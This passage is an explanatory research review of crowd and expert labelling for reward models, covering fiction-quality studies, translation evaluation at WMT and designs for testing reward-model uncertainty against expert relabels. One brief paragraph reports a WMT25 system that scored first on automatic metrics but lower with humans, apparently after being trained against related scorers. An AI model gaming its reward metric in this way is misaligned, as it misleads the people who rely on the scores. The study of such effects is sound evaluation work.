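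Researchers could obtain an overturn rate for code fairly cheaply by having generalists label HelpSteer3-Preference's code pairs without seeing the engineers' labels. This would reverse the usual order of relabelling but produce the same comparison. The result would cover only pairs on which at least three engineers broadly agreed, so it would leave out many close calls.

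## Creative writing: trained writers and general readers on the same passages

Creative writing is the hardest case for treating an expert's label as the correct one, because readers who disagree about whether a paragraph of fiction is well written can't test it the way engineers can run a program. But unlike law and programming, it has a large study in which experts and non-experts judged the same pairs.

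Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Nearly all had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) or were studying for one. Three writers imitated each of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Junot Díaz, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same prompt, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the passage.

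The researchers paired each human excerpt with an AI one and hid the sources. Three of the 28 writers and 19 of the 516 general readers, all college graduates from Prolific, judged each pair. No writer judged their own work. Both groups chose the better-written excerpt, then compared the pair with the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. This produced 6,600 judgements on 150 pairs. A later stage with a specially trained model added 4,320 judgements on 90 pairs, for a total of 10,920. These figures come from a November 2026 revision of the study, which first appeared in October 2025 with fewer general readers.

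### Opposite preferences

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Their ratio divides the odds of a reader choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so a value below 1 means readers preferred the human excerpt. For example, if readers choose the AI excerpt 27% of the time, its odds are 0.27/0.73, or 0.37, and the human excerpt's are 0.73/0.27, or 2.70, so the ratio is about 0.14.

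For writing quality, the ratio was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. Trained readers chose the AI excerpt 27% of the time, not the 12% that 0.13 would imply if it were read as plain odds. The table gives ratios and percentages for the three prompted models together and for the specially trained model.

| Question and type of AI | Trained readers: odds ratio | Chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | Chose AI |
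|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

With prompted models, trained readers clearly favoured the human writers on quality, and general readers favoured the AI by a smaller margin. Trained readers chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's excerpts only 19% of the time, but chose Claude's 43% of the time, which is statistically compatible with an even split. General readers liked GPT-4o's excerpts best and chose them 62% of the time. All three models are now obsolete, so the study is a poor guide to how well AI writes today, but the difference between the two groups of readers is still informative.

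### What a majority label is worth

Trained readers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for trained readers and from 0.08 to 0.26 for general readers, depending on the task. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, a kappa of 0.41 would mean that two trained readers agreed on 77% of pairs, compared with 60% by chance. A kappa of 0.08 would mean that two general readers agreed on 55%, compared with 51% by chance.

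At these lowest values, the standard formula for pooling raters implies that about eight general readers together are as consistent as one trained reader. The 19 general readers on each pair would together be nearly as consistent as the three trained readers. But developers rarely collect 19 votes per pair, and two separate panels of five general readers would pick the same winner only a little over 60% of the time.

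A majority label from a small general panel is therefore weak evidence of which of two excerpts people prefer. The overall lean towards AI is much more certain because it rests on 2,850 judgements, and a reward model trained on many such labels could learn it. Collecting more votes per pair would make each label more stable without bringing it closer to the trained readers' choice. Mixing the groups would not help much if one is much larger. When Chakrabarty and colleagues pooled their readers to compare authors, general readers supplied 63 of the 72 votes per author.

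### After fine-tuning

For the later stage, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into short excerpts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to reproduce each excerpt from a description of its contents. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated.

After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's excerpts on quality, and the trained readers' preferences had shifted more. Trained readers chose GPT-4o's excerpts 19% of the time when the model was only prompted and 58% after it was fine-tuned, while general readers went from 62% to 70%. The comparison is not exact, because the prompted excerpts covered all 50 authors, but it suggests that fine-tuning removed something the trained readers had objected to in the prompted prose. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3%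 of the fine-tuned ones.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, took separate majority votes from three trained readers and five lay judges on each pair of human and AI excerpts. With prompted models, the trained majority preferred the human excerpt on 82.7% of pairs and the lay majority on 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the trained majority preferred the AI excerpt on 62.2% of pairs and the lay majority on 68.9%, a gap of 6.7 points that was no longer statistically significant.

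This isn't an independent replication, because two of the three authors are the same, as are the 28 writers, the 50 imitated authors and the design of 150 and 90 pairs. The follow-up had only 131 lay judges. In the larger sample, the gap in individual votes after fine-tuning was 12 points and clearly significant. The evidence therefore supports a smaller gap, but doesn't show that the groups came to agree.

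As in the legal example, the totals give only a range for the overturn rate. The majorities in the follow-up could have picked opposite winners on 39% to 73% of the pairs with prompted models, and on 7% to 69% of those with fine-tuned models. If the groups' choices had been unrelated, the overturn rates would have been about 54% and 45%. The researchers have published the individual judgements, so anyone could count the actual overturns.

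### A wrong dose and a disputed rhythm

Suppose a crowd rater prefers an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a pharmacist overturns the label. The pharmacist is right because taking that much will harm the patient, whichever answer raters or pharmacists like. The safe dose is in a reference book, which can also show whether the pharmacist has made a mistake.

If a trained reader prefers a passage for its varied sentence rhythm and a general reader finds it jerky, no reference book can settle the disagreement. The trained reader may have noticed more or may just want something else, and the label would be the same either way. Disagreements about how well a passage imitates a style fall between this case and those a reference book can settle, because readers can at least compare the imitation with the original.

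Trained readers chose the human excerpt 73% of the time and general readers 43%. Carelessness alone can't explain this difference, because random mistakes would pull general readers' choices towards 50% but not below it. The general readers must have either made the same mistake or shared a preference. The earlier correction for expert error can't distinguish the two, because it assumes that one excerpt is better.

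### Trained perception or shared schooling

The best argument for the trained readers is that they agreed with each other more than the lay judges did and often pointed to the same lines. When GPT-4o imitated Tony Tulathimutte, all three trained readers preferred the human version, and two objected to a simile about a spaghetti noodle. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that trained readers discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and unnecessary explanation, while lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences.

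Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt that the AI detector scored as more machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers showed no such aversion. But the researchers had told everyone to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so general readers who rewarded smooth, clear prose were following instructions.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the people who agree had similar training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl on how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades. One trained reader faulted Gemini's imitation of Díaz because it told where the original showed. That criticism may be perceptive, but it is also what the programmes teach. The same 28 people had written the human excerpts, so they were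 comparing AI prose with the work of writers trained like themselves. Physicians also have similar training, but patient outcomes can expose a mistake that all of them make.

General readers' judgements have authority too, because most fiction is written for them. Some may also notice the qualities a critic dislikes and enjoy them. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the AI story more enjoyable than its human counterpart in 67% of comparisons. Readers who understood kitsch in terms of fluency had an 80% chance of enjoying the AI story more when they judged it the kitschier of the two, and a 52% chance when they didn't. For those who understood kitsch as bad art, the chance was 29% when they judged the AI story kitschier and 91% when they didn't.

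Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer broader evidence that readers apply different standards. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a model that used 17 features, such as sentence length and emotional tone, to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most. The method used no information about the readers' training, but most lay readers ended up in one group and most critics and professional writers in the other. Literature students were split between the two. Sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability mattered more for the lay group, while sentence rhythm, range of topics and rhetorical variety mattered more for the expert group.

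Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the groups mostly read different stories and some of the difference between the groups may come from the stories. For example, critics compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, while business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports a similar pattern, also from separate sets of pairs. An AI judge's scores for novelty matched both expert and crowd preferences, while its scores for whether expressions worked in context matched only the crowd's.

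The MFA study is better evidence that the groups differ, since both read the same passages. But none of this research shows that the difference is only one of taste, because people who notice less would also appear to value different things. Researchers could investigate this by showing general readers the experts' reasons and seeing whether they changed their minds. If they agreed, on rereading, that the spaghetti simile was bad, it would be more reasonable to call their original choice a mistake.

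Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the trained readers and told them they had preferred some AI excerpts to other writers' work. Several began to doubt their judgement, and one worried that they had looked mainly for readability instead of something more original. Prejudice against AI may explain part of this reaction, but a pharmacist who had checked a dose would have no new reason to doubt it after learning that an AI wrote the answer.

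For fiction, developers have to decide whose preferences a reward model should predict before they can count its errors. Trained readers' labels are a sensible target for a tool for literary novelists, and general readers' labels for one that produces popular fiction. Reward models may predict either poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length, with preferences from trained annotators. Standard reward models, which output only a score, failed systematically on these pairs, although reward models can reach 95% accuracy on a benchmark of more objective tasks. Models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% on the matched pairs.

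## Machine translation: professional translators rescore what crowd workers had ranked

Unlike a short story, a translation can be checked against a source text to see whether a rater missed a mistake. Researchers compared lay and professional judgements of translations years before they did the same for chatbot answers, and also tested automatic scorers against the professionals' judgements. Much of this work uses data from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation whose organisers have collected human ratings of competing systems since 2006.

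Most of these raters scored one translation at a time or marked the errors in it, instead of choosing between two. Scores of 90 and 60 show which translation is better and by how much, while a preference pair records only the winner. Two scores can be converted into a preference pair by subtracting one from the other, but this is reliable only if the raters use the scale the same way. If a lenient rater gives one translation 80 and a strict rater gives another 70, the second may still be better.

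### From marked errors to a score

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rescore news translations from WMT 2020. The test sets contained 1,418 segments of one or more sentences for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English. Each segment came in ten versions. People wrote three of these for English to German and two for Chinese to English, and machines produced the rest. Six translators worked on each language pair, and each segment was marked by three of them. They could read the whole document but didn't know which system had produced each version.

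The translators scored each segment with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted up to five errors per segment and gave each a category and a severity. A major error, which could mislead the reader, adds 5 points. A minor error adds 1, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A segment too garbled to pick out individual errors scores 25. The final score is the average over the three translators, and lower is better.

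In an invented example, a system translates "The council will not close the library before June, the mayor said" as "Der Rat wird die Bibliothek vor Juni schließen sagte der Bürgermeister." The first translator marks three errors. The missing "nicht" is a major error (5 points) because it reverses the meaning. "Rat" is a minor error (1 point) because a newspaper would probably write "Stadtrat" for a town council. The missing comma before "sagte" adds 0.1 points, for a total of 6.1. If the second translator marks only the missing "nicht" (5) and the third also marks "Rat" (6), the segment's score is the average of the three totals, 5.7.

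A version that restored "nicht" and kept the other two flaws would score 1.1 with the first translator and win by five points. Someone who read only the German could not tell that a "not" was missing.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. The weight affects the ranking, since one of the two human translations from Chinese would have come last if only minor errors had counted.

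### How far the rankings changed

WMT had originally used crowd workers only for Chinese to English, where they compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese text. For English to German, it had used a mix of researchers and translators. Freitag and colleagues therefore also asked crowd workers, and a separate group of six professionals per language pair, to score the same translations from 0 to 6.

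Ten versions make 45 pairs. The table shows how many of these each group put in the opposite order from the translators who marked errors, counted from the published rankings. WMT had not rated one of the human translations from Chinese, so its ranking for that language covers only 36 pairs.

| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's original ratings | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
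| Crowd workers, simple scale | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professionals, simple scale | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

The professionals produced almost the same ranking whether or not they marked errors, so the choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the rating method. However, the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave only one. For English to German, crowd workers came much closer to the professionals than WMT's supposedly better qualified raters did. WMT had collected less than one rating for every two segments and had rated different documents for different systems, which may explain its poor result better than any lack of expertise.

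The professional translators who marked errors ranked every human translation above every machine translation. On their error scores, where lower is better, the human translations into German scored 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, and the best machine translation scored 2.02. From Chinese, the human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine translation scored 5.03. WMT's crowd workers had rated only one of these human translations and ranked it last of nine.

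WMT's raters had also ranked last a human translation into German that linguists had produced by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues take its low rank as support for the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, but the raters who ranked it last were researchers and translators. The crowd workers ranked it fifth, and the professionals ranked it third.

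Professionals agreed less about single segments than about whole systems. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For single segments, tau between the two groups of professionals was about 0.5, so they ordered roughly 75% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. Some translators were much stricter than others. On translations from Chinese, the strictest deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. This matters less for comparisons because each translator rated all ten versions of a document.

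### Automatic scorers that beat the raters

WMT also runs a competition for automatic metrics, programs that score translations, often by comparing them with a human reference. Freitag and colleagues checked how well the 2020 metrics matched the professionals' ranking of the machine systems. The average tau was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English, so a typical metric put about 82% and 72% of pairs of systems in the same order as the professionals. By the published rankings, WMT's human raters agreed with the professionals on 67% of pairs (14 of 21) and 64% (18 of 28), less often than almost all the metrics did.

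The paper describes this as metrics outperforming crowd workers, which fits Chinese to English better than English to German. For English to German, crowd workers using the simple scale ranked 19 of the 21 pairs of machine systems in the same order as the professionals, which is better than the average metric. With so few systems, the metrics' average taus also fell short of statistical significance.

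Freitag and colleagues don't say which metrics had learned from crowd scores. chrF had not, since it only counts the short strings of characters that a translation shares with the reference, and it reached a tau of 0.8 for English to German. The study therefore shows that an automatic scorer can be more accurate than the people whose ratings are used to test it, but not that it can be more accurate than the people whose ratings it learned from.

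A reward model could be more accurate than its raters if their mistakes were random, since random mistakes would largely cancel out in training. The model would then be right in many of its disagreements with new crowd labels. But if the raters shared a preference for literal translations, that preference wouldn't cancel out, and the model would probably learn it.

When human translations were added to the comparison, the metrics' average tau fell to 0.12 and 0.16, meaning they put about 56% and 58% of pairs in the right order. Many metrics score a translation by its similarity to one reference, so they may give a low score to another good human translation that uses different words. On single segments, the average tau was only 0.23 for English to German and 0.30 for Chinese to English. A reward model has to rank individual answers, so the metrics' success at ranking whole systems is only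 partly reassuring.

Metrics can serve as reward models, though. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs from a reward-model benchmark, where the task was to pick the translation that human raters had scored higher. CometKiwi was right on 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, but on only 59% of Chinese-to-English pairs, where GPT-4o reached 77%.

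### What non-translators overlook

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. For *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank Microsoft's translations against human ones and Google's. The raters saw the sentences in order, each with the ones before and after it.

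On texts originally written in Chinese, the professionals clearly preferred the human translations. The researchers did too, but the gap in estimated quality was about a third as large and not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more. On the first 18 documents, their kappa was 0.254, compared with 0.130 for the researchers. On all 49 documents, the difference was smaller, with kappas of 0.265 and 0.196.

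In the examples, the errors that the non-translators tolerated are mostly omissions and mistranslations. One human translation of a sentence about the makeover of a loft left out the loft and described work on the building's design. Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's machine translation, while one of the three researchers called the two equal. Another human translation left out that a library was downtown and that an event concerned its history. Two of the researchers saw no difference between it and Microsoft's version, but both professionals again preferred Microsoft's, so they weren't simply favouring human work.

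WMT's 2019 results led to further claims of human parity, and of superhuman performance from English to German. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, retested these claims on about 300 sentences per language pair. The table shows how often professional translators and non-translators preferred the human translation or the machine's; the remaining judgments were ties. The non-translators were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language.

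| Language pair | Translators: human / machine | Non-translators: human / machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36.9% / 34.9% | 36.7% / 42.3% |
| English to Russian | 42.3% / 34.4% | 45.5% / 35.8% |
| German to English, first translator | 46% / 34% | 19% / 66% |
| German to English, second translator | 57% / 35% | (same person as above) |

For English to German, neither group had a significant preference, so the claim of superhuman performance failed but the claim of parity held. For Russian, the claim of parity failed with both groups, so expertise can't explain why WMT's raters had reached a different result. Toral had also given both groups more context than WMT's raters had.

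The sharpest reversal, from German to English, rests on a single non-translator. The translators also rated a second human translation below the first and about level with the machine's. WMT's raters had used this weaker translation as the reference for judging the others. The machine's wording was closer to that reference than the better human translation's was, which may have favoured the machine.

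### Error marking in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, marking errors was WMT's standard method, but the people doing it were not always professional translators. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the 16 language pairs used MQM. The others used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark major and minor errors without categories, then score the segment from 0 to 100. Professional translators rated some pairs, and students, linguists and a company's own employees rated others. For six more, the organisers used what they call a paid expert crowd of bilingual people who had performed well on the Toloka platform.

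Raters can differ in thoroughness even when they use an error-marking form. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov and colleagues (2025) gave raters with stronger qualifications nearly the same ESA task as WMT's raters. The more qualified raters marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's raters, but they also spent about two and a half minutes on each segment instead of 34 seconds. The comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of time, and some of the extra marks may be matters of taste.

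WMT's organisers found similar problems when a machine-translation researcher with experience as a translator reviewed the paid crowd's 2025 ratings for English to Serbian. The raters had left some nonexistent words unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors. The researcher then marked nine versions of each of 40 documents afresh. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed ahead of the human translation, but two other systems did notably worse than in the official results. This is close to expert relabelling, but agreement between experts can't be measured with only one expert.

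The 2025 results also show how a good automatic scorer can mislead once developers train a system to score well on it. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs, but human raters placed it much lower on several. From English to Icelandic, they gave it 63.2, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers used automatic scorers as the reward in training, including some closely related to those used in the ranking.

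In 2026, WMT moved closer to the side-by-side comparisons used for reward models. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in several translations on one screen and score each translation. With three at a time, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the typical difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points. Unlike a simple choice between translations, this method records errors and absolute scores.

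WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation for that year's competition and dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. It also uses the human scores to evaluate automatic scorers, which have kept improving. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that its best evaluator, built on a language model, finds errors as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost.

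## How to test uncertainty against expert labels

To test whether a reward model is less certain where experts overturn the crowd's labels, researchers need to compare its uncertainty on those pairs with its uncertainty on pairs where experts uphold the labels. They also need experts to label pairs the model ranked confidently, because otherwise they can't tell how many of those crowd labels the experts would have overturned.

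### Before the experts start

The test should use crowd-labelled pairs that the reward model hasn't trained on and whose prompts don't appear in its training data. Before any expert sees the pairs, researchers should choose their main measure of uncertainty and record which answer the model ranked higher in each pair and how uncertain it was. If they try ten measures once they have the expert labels, one may match those labels by luck.

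The spread of an ensemble's scores can overstate its uncertainty about how two answers compare. Suppose one reward model gives two answers 2.0 and 0.9, and another gives them 12.0 and 10.9. The margin is 1.1 in both cases, but the scores are ten points apart. *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles to keep their scores centred on zero, so that this kind of difference isn't counted as uncertainty. Researchers could instead measure the spread of the margins.

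Next, they sort the pairs by uncertainty, divide them into groups and draw a random sample from each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to estimate how often a language model answers correctly. The design uses the model's stated confidence only to form the groups, so the estimate is right on average even if the confidence is badly calibrated.

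### What the experts see and record

At least two experts judge each pair independently, without seeing the crowd label or the model's scores. The answers in each pair should appear in random order, and confident and uncertain pairs should be mixed so that experts can't guess which are suspect. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which audited AI-generated labels for a collection of 19,405 publications, hid the labels and the AI's reasons from its human reviewer.

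Experts need a "cannot tell" option, separate from a tie, for answers they can't judge. Researchers should decide in advance how to count ties and "cannot tell" responses. If experts overturn 90 of 300 labels and name no winner on another 60 pairs, the overturn rate is 30% of all pairs but 37.5% of those with a winner. How they are counted also affects the comparison between groups if ties are more common on uncertain pairs.

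When two experts disagree, a third can decide between their labels, again without seeing the crowd label. Researchers should keep the first two experts' labels to measure agreement. They should also send the third expert some pairs on which the first two agreed, because disputed pairs alone aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

### An example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose that researchers hold out 10,000 pairs and separate the 1,000 most uncertain from the other 9,000. Experts relabel 300 from each group.

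| | Most uncertain 1,000 | Other 9,000 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs relabelled | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Labels overturned | 90 (30%) | 30 (10%) | 120 (20%) |
| Pairs that each relabelled pair represents | 3.3 | 30 | |
| Estimated overturns in the whole group | 300 | 900 | 1,200 (12%) |

The overall overturn rate is 12%. Pooling the samples gives 20%, which is too high because half of the relabelled pairs come from the uncertain group, and that group makes up only a tenth of the dataset. The correct estimate weights each group's overturn rate by its share of the dataset. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) calls this the stratified human mean.

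Experts overturn the uncertain pairs at 2.5 times the overall rate, so uncertainty helps locate wrong labels. But the 1,000 uncertain pairs account for only a quarter of the estimated overturns (300 of 1,200). Relabelling only those pairs would miss the other 900, which are spread across the remaining 9,000 pairs.

Equal samples are better than proportional ones for testing uncertainty but worse for estimating the overall rate. Dividing the 600 pairs in proportion to group size, 60 and 540, would reduce the margin of error on the overall rate from about 3.0 to 2.5 percentage points, but would increase the margin on the 20-point difference between the groups from about 5.5 to 11.5 points. When Choi and colleagues used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal samples and 2.46 with proportional ones.

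They also tested whether an AI judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. People still have to check some of the judge's verdicts to measure its error rate. On one benchmark, using a judge took fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only 6 of 56 combinations of judge and model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate by accepting nearly all of them, but it then helps little in finding the wrong ones.

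### The pairs nobody checks

Checking mostly suspicious cases causes an error that medical researchers call partial verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only if a blood marker exceeds a threshold. Doctors therefore learn little about cancers in men whose marker is below the threshold.

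*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling for binary diagnostic tests* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) simulates a milder version, in which doctors verify 80% of positive test results and 40% of negative ones. Among the verified patients, a test that detects 60% of cases would appear to detect 75%. Weighting each verified patient by the inverse of their chance of verification (1.25 for positives and 2.5 for negatives) brings the estimate back to 60%.

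Weighting can't help if one group had no chance of being checked. If experts relabelled only the 1,000 uncertain pairs, all the overturns would seem to be on uncertain pairs, when only a quarter are. Very small samples are nearly as bad. If experts relabelled 30 of the 9,000 other pairs and overturned three, each overturn would represent 300 pairs, so one more or fewer would change the estimated total by 300.

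Researchers can still focus on suspicious labels if every label keeps some chance of being selected. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, used such a method on 33,403 species labels for wildlife records from Kenya. The method selects records for expert review partly at random and partly by how much each review is likely to improve the estimate, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. It typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also let the auditor stop at any time.

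### From overturn rates to AUROC

Dividing pairs into two groups discards most of the information in an uncertainty score. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) uses the whole ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen overturned pair has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen upheld pair, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every overturned pair is more uncertain than every upheld one.

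The example can be scored this way if all pairs within a group count as tied. The uncertain group contains 25% of the overturned pairs and about 8% of the upheld ones (700 of 8,800). A random overturned pair is therefore more uncertain than a random upheld pair 23% of the time, less uncertain 6% of the time and tied 71% of the time. The AUROC is 0.23 plus half of 0.71, or about 0.59. It needs weighting as much as the overturn rate does, because the sample contains too many uncertain pairs. Without weights, the same expert labels would give 0.66.

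### Why the test has to be run twice

An overturned label and a wrong ranking by the reward model are different events. In the opening section's example of 1,000 pairs, the model inherited 160 crowd mistakes, corrected 90 and made 150 errors of its own. Suppose it was uncertain about 300 of these pairs, distributed as follows.

| Outcome | Pairs | Uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking that matches the crowd | 600 | 120 |
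| Inherited error | 160 | 20 |
| Crowd mistake that the model corrected | 90 | 60 |
| The model's own error | 150 | 100 |

The first test compares the 250 overturned labels with the 750 upheld ones. The model was uncertain about 32% of the overturned pairs and 29% of the upheld ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.51. The second compares the 310 pairs the model ranked wrongly, according to the expert labels, with the 690 it ranked correctly. The model was uncertain about 39% of the wrong rankings and 26% of the correct ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. If researchers had used crowd labels to decide which rankings were wrong, the AUROC would have been 0.74.

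The same uncertainty scores thus look useful when tested against crowd labels but barely help find the labels that experts overturn, because the model was confident about 140 of the 160 inherited errors and a test based on crowd labels counts those as correct. *RewardUQ* sorts rankings by whether they are right and whether they are confident, which is a good way to present the run on the model's errors. But it defines a right ranking as one that matches the dataset's label, so this run has to use the expert label instead of the crowd's.

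A developer needs the run on overturned labels to decide which crowd labels to recheck, or the run on wrong rankings to be warned when the reward model gives a chatbot the wrong reward.

### Expert mistakes, subjects and length

Random mistakes by experts make any uncertainty measure look worse than it is. Some correct crowd labels end up among the overturned pairs and some wrong ones among the upheld pairs, so the two groups become more alike. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect on AUROC. Their formula simplifies to

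measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

where p is the share of overturns that are justified and q is the share of upheld labels that are correct. The earlier correction for expert error gave an example in which 157 of 250 overturns were justified and 730 of 750 upheld labels were correct. With those figures, p is 0.63, q is 0.97 and a true AUROC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.62. The formula assumes that, among crowd labels that are right, and likewise among those that are wrong, expert mistakes are unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

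That assumption is doubtful, because a pair that is hard for the model may also be hard for the expert. In the 10,000-pair example, suppose the crowd was wrong on 5% of the pairs in both groups, so the model's uncertainty did not predict crowd errors. If experts erred on about 28% of the uncertain pairs and 6% of the others, they would still overturn 30% of the uncertain pairs and 10% of the others. Two experts would then disagree with each other on about 40% of the uncertain pairs and 10% of the others. Researchers should therefore measure expert agreement, and correct for expert error, separately at each level of uncertainty.

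Differences between subjects can also create a misleading association between uncertainty and overturned labels. Suppose experts overturn 30% of the labels on 5,000 medical pairs and 10% of those on 5,000 general pairs, and uncertainty is unrelated to overturns within each subject. The reward model's uncertainty is generally higher on medical pairs, so the more uncertain half of the data contains 4,000 medical pairs and 1,000 general ones. Experts will overturn 26% of the labels in that half and 14% in the other. Uncertainty helps identify the more difficult subject here, which may be useful, but it doesn't help separate wrong medical labels from right ones.

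Santilli and colleagues found a similar problem with answer length when they tested ways to detect language models' wrong answers. Some uncertainty measures rise with length because they multiply the probabilities of successive words. Some automatic marking methods also penalise length, so they mark as wrong many answers that have high uncertainty scores. When these methods marked the answers, length alone detected errors about as well as proper uncertainty measures, but it did worse than all of them when a language model did the marking.

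Length could have the opposite effect. A reward model that learned from the crowd to prefer longer answers may be most confident when one answer is much longer. Experts who prefer short answers will then overturn many confident rankings, even where the longer answer is just as accurate. Researchers can check for these effects by calculating AUROC within each subject and among pairs with similar differences in length. They can also test whether length alone predicts overturns as well as the model's uncertainty does.

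### How Skywork verified its labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a relabelling procedure, though its purpose was to produce training data. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair. They weren't always experts in the subject. They could use search engines and leading language models, but couldn't leave the decision to a model. They had to search the web for factual questions, and they had a language model run code. They discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better.

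The researchers later relabelled these pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original human labels.

| Method of relabelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

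People working without language models disagreed with the original labels on 19% of objective pairs and 24% of subjective ones. This suggests that an expert's tools can affect the overturn rate, so a relabelling study should report which tools its experts had. But the comparison favours methods that use language models, because the original annotators had used them too.

The procedure gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model had ranked wrongly or with little confidence. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but because the pairs weren't a random sample, they can't show how often labels are wrong in the whole dataset.

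A separate check did use random samples. Two reward models had helped decide which labels in a large pool to keep or reverse. People agreed with 92% of the reversals but only 86% of the kept labels.

### Buying expert labels above a threshold

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses uncertainty to decide which expert labels to buy. Its method, PAC labelling, starts with an uncertainty score and a cheap label for every item, with the cheap labels coming from an AI model or a crowd. Experts first label a random pilot sample. For each possible uncertainty threshold, the method uses this sample to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the error that would remain if items below the threshold kept their cheap labels. It then picks a threshold whose estimate is within the user's limit, and experts label every item above that threshold.

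The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is at most ε. The user chooses α and ε. If both are 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of producing a dataset with no more than 5% wrong labels. The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but the method then requires more expert labels.

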